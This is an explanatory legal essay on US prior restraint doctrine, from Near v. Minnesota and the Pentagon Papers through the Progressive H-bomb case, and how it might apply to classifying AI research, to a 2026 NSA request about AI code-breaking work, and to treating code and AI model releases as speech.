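# First Amendment prior restraint doctrine and restrictions on releasing AI models

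## When may the US government stop a publication in advance?

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that forbids speech before it happens. American courts allow a fair amount of punishment after publication, for libel or espionage for example, but they very rarely allow prior restraints. The doctrine rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and judges developed it in cases about newspapers, pamphlets and films. Lawyers now argue over how it applies when the government wants to hold back dangerous research or decide whether a company may release an AI model.

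Hostility to prior restraint is older than the United States. Until 1695 England licensed every press and printer, and nobody could lawfully publish without prior approval from state or church, as Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* recounts. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist whom the American founders read, defined press freedom as the absence of that system. In his view, a man could publish what he pleased but then had to "take the consequence of his own temerity". James Madison and later critics thought this definition too narrow, because a press free of censors is worth little if the state can jail people for harmless articles. Modern law limits both prior restraint and punishment after publication, but it limits prior restraint much more strictly.

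Part of the reason is timing. A prosecutor has to wait for publication and then win a trial, while an injunction, a court order forbidding a named person to do something, can stop the speech before it reaches the public. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in a 1976 opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that the threat of later punishment "chills" speech, while a prior restraint "freezes" it, at least for a time. Disobeying an injunction is also riskier than breaking a statute. Someone who breaks a statute can argue at trial that it is unconstitutional, but under *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), someone who disobeys an injunction usually cannot use that defense.

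Censors also have an incentive to block too much. Justice William Brennan wrote in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a censor's business is to censor, so he will probably care less about free expression than a court would. An official can expect blame for letting something harmful through, but few people will complain about a blocked article they never got to see.

### Near v. Minnesota (1931)

The Supreme Court first struck down a prior restraint on the press in a case about *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper published by Jay Near and Howard Guilford. A 1925 Minnesota law let courts shut down, as a public nuisance, any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory newspaper, magazine or other periodical". Officials used the law against the paper in 1927.

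The paper was crudely antisemitic. It also accused the police chief of taking graft and consorting with gangsters, the mayor of inefficiency, and the county attorney of knowing about the rackets and doing too little, as Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes (1931) summarised in *Near v. State of Minnesota Olson*. The police chief had already stopped vendors from selling the paper, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*. The county attorney brought the suit, and a judge barred all future editions while the case ran. After a trial in which the only evidence was the complaint and the issues of the paper, he permanently forbade the defendants to publish any "malicious, scandalous or defamatory newspaper" under any title. If they disobeyed, they could be fined $1,000 or spend a year in the county jail.

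The Supreme Court reversed by 5 votes to 4. In the majority opinion, which Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota* reprints in edited form, the Chief Justice looked at how the law worked in practice. Officials could bring a publisher before a judge, and unless he proved that his charges were true and that he had good motives and justifiable ends, printing anything similar afterwards would be contempt of court. "This is of the essence of censorship," the Chief Justice wrote. He reasoned that allowing truth as a defence did not make the law constitutional, because a legislature that could demand such proof here could demand it of any newspaper at any time, before a judge or an administrator. Officials whom the press had wronged could sue for libel, he noted.

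Justice Pierce Butler's dissent, excerpted in Princeton University's *Prior Restraint of Expression*, denied that the injunction in *Near* was a prior restraint. Butler argued that Blackstone's licenser read manuscripts before anyone printed them, whereas the Minnesota judge acted after a hearing, on issues already in circulation. That was true of the first nine issues, but the injunction governed every later issue, which no judge had read. On Justia's reading of later cases, the doctrine mainly targets orders issued before a court has finally decided that the speech lacks protection, so a permanent injunction against particular words already judged unlawful is easier to defend. That reasoning doesn't support the *Near* injunction, which was permanent but covered words that nobody had yet written.

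Hughes wrote that the government could still restrain speech in advance in "exceptional cases", and he gave examples. In wartime it could stop people from obstructing recruitment or from publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". It could also act against obscenity and against incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. The case was about a newspaper that wrote about corrupt policemen, so the Court did not need to rule on any of these exceptions. His remarks on them are therefore dicta, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow, though the troopship example has long been cited.

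### The Pentagon Papers (1971)

Forty years later the government tried to rely on something close to the wartime exception. *The New York Times* had obtained a classified 47-volume history of American decision-making on Vietnam, and its staff studied it for about three months before printing the first instalment in June 1971. The Nixon administration asked for an injunction against the *Times*, and then for another against *The Washington Post*. The cases went from first filing to final judgment in less than three weeks.

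In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the newspapers. In an unsigned opinion of a few sentences, the Court held that any system of prior restraint comes to it "bearing a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", that the government carries a heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and that the government had not met that burden. The majority agreed on nothing further, and all nine Justices wrote separately.

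Hugo Black and William Douglas thought courts could never enjoin the news. Brennan allowed a single narrow exception, based on Hughes's example of the troopship. The government would have to prove that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event "kindred to imperiling the safety of a transport already at sea". He was willing to assume that the exception might cover information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, even in peacetime. But the government argued that publication "could" or "might" do harm, and Brennan thought such conjecture could not support even a temporary order while judges studied the documents.

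Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, was convinced that the executive was right about some of the documents, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would surely result in "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Stewart's test and Brennan's both demand near-certainty and immediacy, but they differ over the kind of harm. A document certain to wreck an alliance within days would arguably meet Stewart's test, but it would be less likely to meet Brennan's, which requires harm comparable to the sinking of a ship.

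White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he still voted for the newspapers, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Congress had made it a crime to disclose various defence secrets but had not authorised injunctions against publishing them. Thurgood Marshall based his whole vote on this lack of authorisation. Congress had refused in 1917 to let the president ban the publication of defence information by proclamation, and in 1957 it rejected a proposal to make it a crime for anyone to disclose classified information. Marshall thought the courts should not grant by injunction a power that Congress had withheld.

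Stewart wrote that even if Congress authorised such suits, courts would still have to decide whether the law was constitutional. But a statute would remove Marshall's objection, which White partly shared, that Congress had not authorised the suit. The government had such a statute in 1979, when it sued *The Progressive* magazine over an article about the hydrogen bomb. White also warned the newspapers that they could still be prosecuted after winning, and that he would have "no difficulty" upholding criminal convictions on facts too weak for an injunction.

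The dissenters objected first to the haste. Burger complained that no judge in the case knew all the facts, and John Harlan noted that the parties' briefs had reached the Court less than two hours before argument. Harlan thought a court should confirm that the dispute concerned foreign relations and that the Secretary of State or of Defense had personally concluded that disclosure would do irreparable harm to national security, but should not then second-guess that prediction. Harry Blackmun wanted the cases sent back for a proper trial under standards that he said nobody had yet developed. All three would have blocked publication of the disputed documents in the meantime.

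The short unsigned opinion binds later courts on the presumption against prior restraints, the government's burden of overcoming it, and the result on those facts. Brennan's and Stewart's tests and the dissents are not binding. Only White joined Stewart's opinion, but its test carries more practical weight than that suggests because the newspapers needed both Justices' votes for a majority. By Justia's count, at least five Justices, perhaps six, accepted that some prior restraints on publication would be constitutional, contrary to how the case is popularly remembered. Despite the heavy presumption, temporary court orders delayed the stories for days while the judges decided.

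### Nebraska Press v. Stuart (1976)

The Pentagon Papers opinions left judges with a strong presumption against prior restraints but little guidance on how to test a particular order. The Court came closer to providing a test five years later, in a case about a murder trial. In October 1975, police found six members of a family dead in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people, and arrested Erwin Simants. The trial judge feared that coverage would make it impossible to find an impartial jury, so he forbade the press to report Simants's confession, among other things, until the jury had been chosen. The state's supreme court narrowed the order but left it in force. It expired in January 1976, before the US Supreme Court ruled.

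All nine Justices agreed that the order was invalid. Burger, who had dissented in 1971, wrote for the Court. He borrowed a formula from the appeals judge Learned Hand, under which a court weighs "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability". He then examined the record on three questions, which Constitutional Law Reporter's *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (2014) reproduces. In general terms, they are how grave and likely the harm is, whether milder measures would prevent it, and whether the order would work.

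Nebraska's case was strongest on the harm from publicity. The judge could reasonably expect intense coverage, though its effect on jurors who had not yet been chosen was, Burger wrote, "of necessity speculative". The state's case was weak on milder measures, because the judge had not found that moving the trial, postponing it, questioning jurors closely or instructing them firmly would fail. The order was also unlikely to work. A Nebraska court had limited power over news organisations elsewhere, and rumours would spread through such a small town without any newspaper, perhaps in a more damaging form than accurate reports. Part of the order was invalid in any case, because it covered evidence given in open court.

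In the Pentagon Papers case, White had already doubted that an injunction could do much once so many unauthorised people had the documents. Justice Lewis Powell's Nebraska concurrence made effectiveness a strict requirement, saying that no restraint should issue if earlier publicity, or publicity from sources outside the order, would make it useless. Burger did not go that far, and he declined to rule out a valid gag order in the future. Brennan, with Stewart and Marshall, would have ruled out gag orders on reporting about criminal justice.

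### Licensing schemes

An injunction names a person and usually a publication, while a licensing scheme makes speech or another activity unlawful for everyone who lacks an official's advance permission. Such a scheme is much closer to the press licensing that England ended in 1695. From the 1930s onwards, the Supreme Court struck down a series of local laws that required permits to hand out literature or hold meetings and gave officials discretion over who received one.

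The Court gave films less protection. In 1961 a divided Court allowed Chicago to require a licence before a cinema showed a film, so that censors could screen for obscenity. *Freedman v. Maryland* then set conditions for such licensing. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors, and Maryland conceded that they would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because the state's procedure required an exhibitor who lost before the censors to start the court case himself and didn't guarantee him a quick ruling.

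The *Freedman* safeguards apply to any licence that works as censorship. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, and to refuse a licence, he must go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected. The court must rule promptly. *Bernstein*, a challenge to export controls on encryption software, was partly about whether a licence for computer code needed the same procedures.

It is unclear which licensing schemes these safeguards can save, because they come from obscenity cases. Obscenity has no First Amendment protection, so the procedure is meant to separate unprotected films from protected ones quickly. Brennan, who wrote *Freedman*, said in a footnote to his Pentagon Papers opinion that such cases were "not in point" where everyone agreed that the material was protected. On his view, even with good procedures, a government that wants to license protected speech because it is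 dangerous needs a justification comparable to the troopship example.

Many permit rules don't depend on what anyone says, and courts review them less strictly. This difference reflects two general tests for laws that burden speech. Strict scrutiny applies to most laws that target speech for its content. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of pursuing it. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws aimed at something other than the message, such as noise or crowding. The government then needs a substantial interest and may not burden speech much more than necessary. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny and often win under intermediate scrutiny, so much of the litigation is about which test applies.

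*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) applied this distinction to licensing. Chicago required a permit for park events of more than fifty people. The district had refused some applications from organisers of rallies for legalising marijuana, who argued that *Freedman* required it to go to court itself whenever it refused a permit. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the permit rule applied to picnics and football matches as much as to protests and did not depend on anyone's opinions. Permit standards must still be definite enough for a court to check officials' decisions, because otherwise officials could favour speakers they like. Two years later, in a case Justia cites about licences for adult businesses, the Court likewise held that neutral, nondiscretionary criteria did not require an unusually fast judicial decision.

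### Informal pressure

Officials can also stop a publication without an order or a licence. The "heavy presumption" that the Court quoted in 1971 comes from a case of this kind, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people's morals. The commission could not ban anything, but it wrote to book distributors listing titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor pulled the books, and the Court held that the state was running a system of censorship, regardless of how it described the letters.

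Officials may criticise a book or urge a company to drop it, and this violates no one's rights if the company is simply persuaded. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) is the Supreme Court's latest full account of when persuasion becomes coercion. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. A unanimous Court asked whether her conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, whether she has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. The Court held that the NRA's complaint met this test. Because the case had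 not reached trial, the Court took the allegations as true and did not decide whether Vullo had made the threat.

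## Can dangerous scientific information be suppressed or redacted?

In March 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the government considered a threat to national security. The Supreme Court had refused to bar publication in the Pentagon Papers case. No appeals court ever ruled on the judge's order, so the main authority on suppressing dangerous science is one trial judge's opinion. In most other disputes of this kind, officials have avoided asking a court for an order.

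### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, the author, was a freelance writer who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons and hoped to provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act. He had no security clearance and no leaked documents. Morland (2005) recalled that he read encyclopedias, interviewed physicists and used a $500 travel allowance to take unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made bomb components. He put the information together when a veteran of the wartime bomb project made a passing remark about an encyclopedia drawing.

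The Atomic Energy Act defines restricted data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless officials have declassified it. Such information is secret from the moment of its creation, whoever produces it. Anyone who discloses it with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation commits a crime, and the government may ask a court for an injunction to prevent the disclosure. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that under this theory the government does not have to show that anyone classified or leaked the information. Someone with no clearance could therefore break the law by publishing their own deductions.

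The magazine sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy in late February and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was restricted data. They said they did not want to stop the whole article and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March, seeking only the deletion of technical material. An order to delete passages is still a prior restraint, but it suppresses less speech than a ban on the article, and the judge relied on that difference.

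Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the weapon also takes heavy industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he found that it contained vital concepts missing from the public literature and could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. The magazine called the information easy to obtain, but only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test. Warren answered the argument that other countries would eventually develop the weapon anyway by saying that time itself can be very important. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

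The judge based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He therefore treated the technical passages as the modern counterpart of the troop movements in *Near*.

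Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers decision did not control the case: the documents in 1971 were historical, between three and twenty years old; the government had then shown little beyond possible embarrassment; and this time Congress had passed a specific statute. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the 1971 opinions, because Stewart and White both believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country. The third is much stronger because it answers Marshall's objection.

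The judge added that he would have been justified in granting the injunction even without a statute, because the facts met Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. His own findings make that doubtful. He wrote that the article "could" speed up another country's programme, and such a programme takes years. In effect, he let the enormous size of the harm make up for uncertainty about whether it would happen. Learned Hand's formula, which the Supreme Court used in *Nebraska Press*, allows this, but Stewart's test required that the damage would "surely" result.

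Before issuing the injunction on 26 March, the judge offered both sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists, media representatives and a senior lawyer, but the parties did not settle. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested an out-of-court settlement and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

Because Morland and the editors had declined security clearances, their own lawyers could not tell them what the secret filings contained. In May, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report about hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. The defendants asked the court to lift the injunction, and Warren heard arguments in a closed hearing on 12 June. The government argued that a reader would need Morland's article to make sense of the report, and the injunction stayed in place.

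In September, a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed an open letter to a US senator in which Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out his own guesses about the hydrogen bomb. This made suppressing Morland's article pointless, and the government dropped the case as moot. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a contemporary press report, quotes the government's lawyers as saying that some of their secret court filings were more sensitive than the article. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) contains only the case details and the word "dismissed". The magazine ran the article unaltered in its November issue and printed a page of corrections a month later, because several of the ideas the government had fought to suppress were wrong.

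### What the case is worth as a precedent

A trial judge's opinion binds no other court, so later judges will follow it only if they find it persuasive. Its defenders can argue that technical instructions are a special case, because a weapon design mostly helps people who want to build the weapon, while a report that a general lied about a war can change how citizens vote. Courts have sometimes given instructions less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and the families sought damages for a book already on sale.

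Critics argue that the injunction was unnecessary and then failed. Morland had worked mostly from open sources, Hansen worked out much of the same material without the article, and the lawsuit made far more people curious about the secret than a magazine with about 40,000 readers could have. The failure alone doesn't prove the injunction was useless, since a six-month delay could matter if someone were racing to build a weapon, but no evidence has emerged that this delay slowed anyone down. The opinion's most persuasive point is that a court might enjoin publication of a specific, new and workable technical secret that nobody else was close to finding, though the facts of the case supported that point rather poorly.

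### How officials usually avoid the courts

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* not to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine stopped its presses, cut the article and burned 3,000 printed copies, all without a court order. Officials have generally preferred requests to court orders, because an editor who agrees to a request has no order to appeal.

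The government can, however, compel secrecy for inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency that considers a patent application dangerous can have the Patent Office order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. It can cover work the inventor did privately with private money. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway may lose the patent rights and go to prison, though one who complies can claim compensation. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time.

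Secrecy orders look much like prior restraints, and they have survived partly because few inventors have challenged them on First Amendment grounds. The government can also argue that the inventor applied for a patent, which is a legal monopoly and not a right to speak. That argument would not apply to a scientist who only wants to publish.

In 1978 the government used this power to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, over an encryption device. It withdrew the order after public protest. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida,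 who sat on the group, dissented. Because the arrangement was voluntary, it avoided a constitutional fight but could not stop an author determined to publish. The export controls at issue in *Bernstein*, by contrast, were compulsory.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt at redaction in biology began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams, which wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. This was dual-use research, meaning it had legitimate uses but its results could also help someone cause serious harm.

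In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no power to compel anyone. The journals were willing to consider withholding the details if the government created a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, such as those tracking outbreaks in Asia. Officials struggled to design a system for this, partly because export control and freedom of information laws made selective sharing difficult.

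A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. It concluded that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse and that the data could help with surveillance. Both papers came out within three months. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence.

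The US government would have needed a statute to order the deletions, and it would probably have had to prove near-certain harm to a judge while its own experts disagreed. A recommendation needs neither a statute nor such proof, because a journal that is free to refuse is not restrained, provided officials do not back the request with threats. Redaction also failed on practical grounds, because the people who most needed the details were numerous, spread across many countries, and hard to separate from everyone else.

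Conditions on funding fall between a recommendation and a mandate. The government may decide what research it pays for, and a scientist who dislikes the terms can turn the money down. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal trial court struck down a restriction on speech within a funded programme, a contract term that required researchers on an artificial heart project to get official approval before publishing preliminary results.

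US policy on dual-use biology still relies mainly on conditions attached to federal funding. A 2024 policy, due to take effect in May 2025, required reviews of risky pathogen research that received federal money. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it, to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible), and to write grant terms under which violators could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Grant terms do not bind a private company that pays for its own experiments. For research without federal money, the order called for a strategy and for proposed legislation wherever the government lacked authority.

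### Classifying AI research

Most advanced AI research is privately funded, so keeping some of it secret would probably require a government mandate. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine one modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Agencies could classify sensitive findings, including those made outside government, and researchers could publish them only after declassification. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has this authority today and that Congress would have to grant it. They also conclude that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, so enforcing the scheme could amount to a "classic prior restraint".

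In their view, a classification label is not itself a restraint, and the constitutional problem arises when the government enforces it, as it did by suing the *Times*. That seems too generous to the scheme they describe. The Pentagon Papers were the government's own documents, but under this scheme private researchers would need an official's permission to publish their own work and could be punished for publishing without it. That requirement would be a licensing scheme as soon as it took effect, even if the government never sought an injunction.

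Mark and Scher think the scheme would survive only if the government had hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They attribute that test to the Supreme Court as a whole, though it comes from Justice Stewart's separate opinion. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) describes the analysis as a starting point. The nuclear comparison in particular needs more testing.

The Atomic Energy Act shows that Congress can write a law restricting dangerous scientific information, but not that such a law is constitutional, because no appeals court has ruled on the Act's application to private speech. By 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, while Mark and Scher acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They add that nuclear secrecy was easier to maintain because a country that learns a bomb's design still needs materials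 that are very hard to get, whereas AI has lower barriers to entry. They take these lower barriers as a reason for stricter secrecy, but a court would also consider that they make secrecy less likely to work.

Breadth is perhaps the most serious difference. Restricted data concerns weapons and nuclear material, but a more efficient training method might improve a translation program, a drug-discovery tool and a system that helps attackers. A rule covering all such methods would suppress much harmless work. A rule limited to a narrower category, such as tested methods for getting a model to design a pathogen, would have a much better chance in court.

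### The 2026 cryptography request

In December 2026 news organisations reported a dispute over findings of this narrower kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (The Jerusalem Post) cited Reuters' sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request.

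In their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They mention neither a pause nor an order, and they endorse the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

On these accounts the government asked the companies rather than ordering them, so the legal question is whether it coerced them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that such decisions belonged to the government, which suggests agreement more than fear. A court applying *Vullo* would still want to know what officials said in private and what they could do to a company that refused. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and likens the NSA's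 role to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, a company might reasonably take a request from the same officials as a warning.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA was also considering proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to give the agency a first look at significant findings, though Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. A duty to notify the agency would burden speech less than a ban if the agency could not block publication. A rule requiring the agency's approval before publication would be a licence, and the government would have to defend it as one. The joint statement would make such a rule harder to defend, because it says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

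### A worked example: removing a methods section

Suppose Congress passes a law letting the government ask a court to remove the methods section from an AI paper that gives real help towards a biological weapon, and a company with no federal funding writes such a paper. Marshall's objection would not apply, because Congress has authorized the request, and the government would be asking to remove only the methods section. A judge could then work through the three *Nebraska Press* questions.

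Nobody would dispute the gravity of the harm, so the argument would be about its likelihood. The government would need more than officials' predictions. Its best evidence would be a controlled test in which people who had the methods section got much further than similar people who had only existing publications. The company would reply that building a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, much as Warren conceded about the hydrogen bomb. Under Warren's "disparity of risk" reasoning, the government would probably win on this question anyway. Under Stewart's test, it might lose unless the methods removed the last serious obstacle for someone who was ready to act.

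The judge would next ask whether less restrictive measures would work. The company might agree to cut the section voluntarily, or share it only with vetted researchers. Suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen their orders. Courts usually prefer prosecution after publication to a prior restraint, but the federal crime of teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction requires intent or knowledge that someone will use the information for violence, so it would not cover a scientist publishing in good faith. Prosecution would also come too late if the harm is a pandemic. The government has a fairly good case on this question if it tried to reach a voluntary agreement and can explain why screening would not be enough.

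Whether an injunction would work depends mostly on timing. If only a handful of employees know the method and the company has kept it confidential, an injunction could hold for a useful period. If a draft is already on a public server, or foreign co-authors have copies, it would restrict the company's speech without protecting anyone. The judge would also have to estimate how soon another team would find the same method, which is difficult because several laboratories often pursue the same idea. With strong test results and an unpublished method, the government could plausibly get a short-term order against the section describing the method. It would have a much weaker case for requiring agency review of every AI paper that touches on biology before publication, because most of those papers would pose no such danger.

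## Are computer code and AI model weights speech?

The prior restraint doctrine protects speech, so a company that invokes it against limits on releasing an AI model has to show that the release is speech. No appeals court has ruled on whether it is. The question matters in practice because in 2026 the government began using export controls to cut off access to AI models. The closest precedents concern ordinary software, and the most famous began with a student who wanted to publish an encryption program.

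### Bernstein and the encryption licence

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He explained it in an academic paper and two programs in C, and later in English instructions that restated the programs almost word for word. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and he would need a licence to "export" it in any of these forms. Export controls require a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad or to release them to foreign nationals. He also had to register as an arms dealer, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case page by EFF, the digital rights group that backed his lawsuit.

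At first the dispute included the paper. According to an account from Bernstein's side, which Froomkin (1996) sent to a mailing list, Bernstein asked for separate decisions on the paper and the code in 1993, but the State Department merged his requests and refused them all. In June 1995, after he had sued, officials wrote that he could publish the paper and that they had never forbidden it. This left the source code in dispute. Source code is the text of a program as people write and read it. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.

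In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss the case, because she considered the source code speech. This was the first such ruling by a US court on a First Amendment claim, according to EFF (1996). In December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, which wrote new rules. Patel struck those down too in 1997.

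A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with her 2 to 1 in May 1999. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) explained that someone can challenge a whole licensing scheme as censorship only if the scheme has a close enough connection to expression. She found that connection because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was only controlling what the program did. Fletcher thought this ignored the fact that programmers also write source code for people to read. She took no position on object code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, called encryption source code a "building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

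The export licensing scheme lacked the time limit and court review that *Freedman* requires of a censorship licence. Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. Fletcher's reasoning left open whether a narrower licence with better procedures could have survived.

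The opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, the rehearing never took place, and the case ended without a binding precedent in the circuit that includes California, where most of the leading AI companies are based. All that remains of *Bernstein*, which people often cite for the slogan "code is speech", is a trial judge's rulings and an appeals opinion with no legal force.

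### Junger and Corley

Two other appeals courts did issue binding opinions, though each is binding only within its own circuit. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), law professor Peter Junger challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and it compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. The court said that what the code does when it runs would matter when a judge applied intermediate scrutiny to the rules, but it sent the case back without deciding whether they would pass.

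In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley for posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech, including object code that programmers share with each other. But it found that the law was aimed at the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an injunction against posting the code. An injunction against publishing a newspaper article would have faced the heavy presumption against prior restraints from the Pentagon Papers case.

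The same court had ruled a year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, that some software is not speech. The case concerned a trading program that gave customers buy and sell signals, which the seller told them to follow without using their own judgment. The court looked at whether the program worked "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". That phrase is also useful for distinguishing AI models that inform people from those that act for them.

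### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. In December 2012 it began posting files that included the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department objected under the arms export rules it had used against Bernstein. The company sued in 2015 but failed to get an order letting it publish while the case continued, and the Supreme Court declined to review that denial (CertPool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*). In June 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to let the company publish the files, and a group of states sued to prevent it.

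New Jersey also acted alone, making it a crime in November 2018 to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law. The Third Circuit ruled against them on 12 February 2026, in an opinion reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

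Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but that "coverage cannot be assumed because code is inherently functional". She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score, because nobody uses a score for a purely practical task. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank would be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it. She thought code was more like aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical tools even though they convey information.

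Under the Third Circuit's rule, anyone who claims protection for code has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A judge looks at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it conveys, if anything. Defense Distributed's complaint listed file formats without saying which files could go straight into a printer or what ideas they conveyed. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add such details.

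Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), an article by a gun-control group, overstates the ruling. The Third Circuit held only that the complaint's allegations were insufficient. It did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they are, and it did not reach the prior restraint claim.

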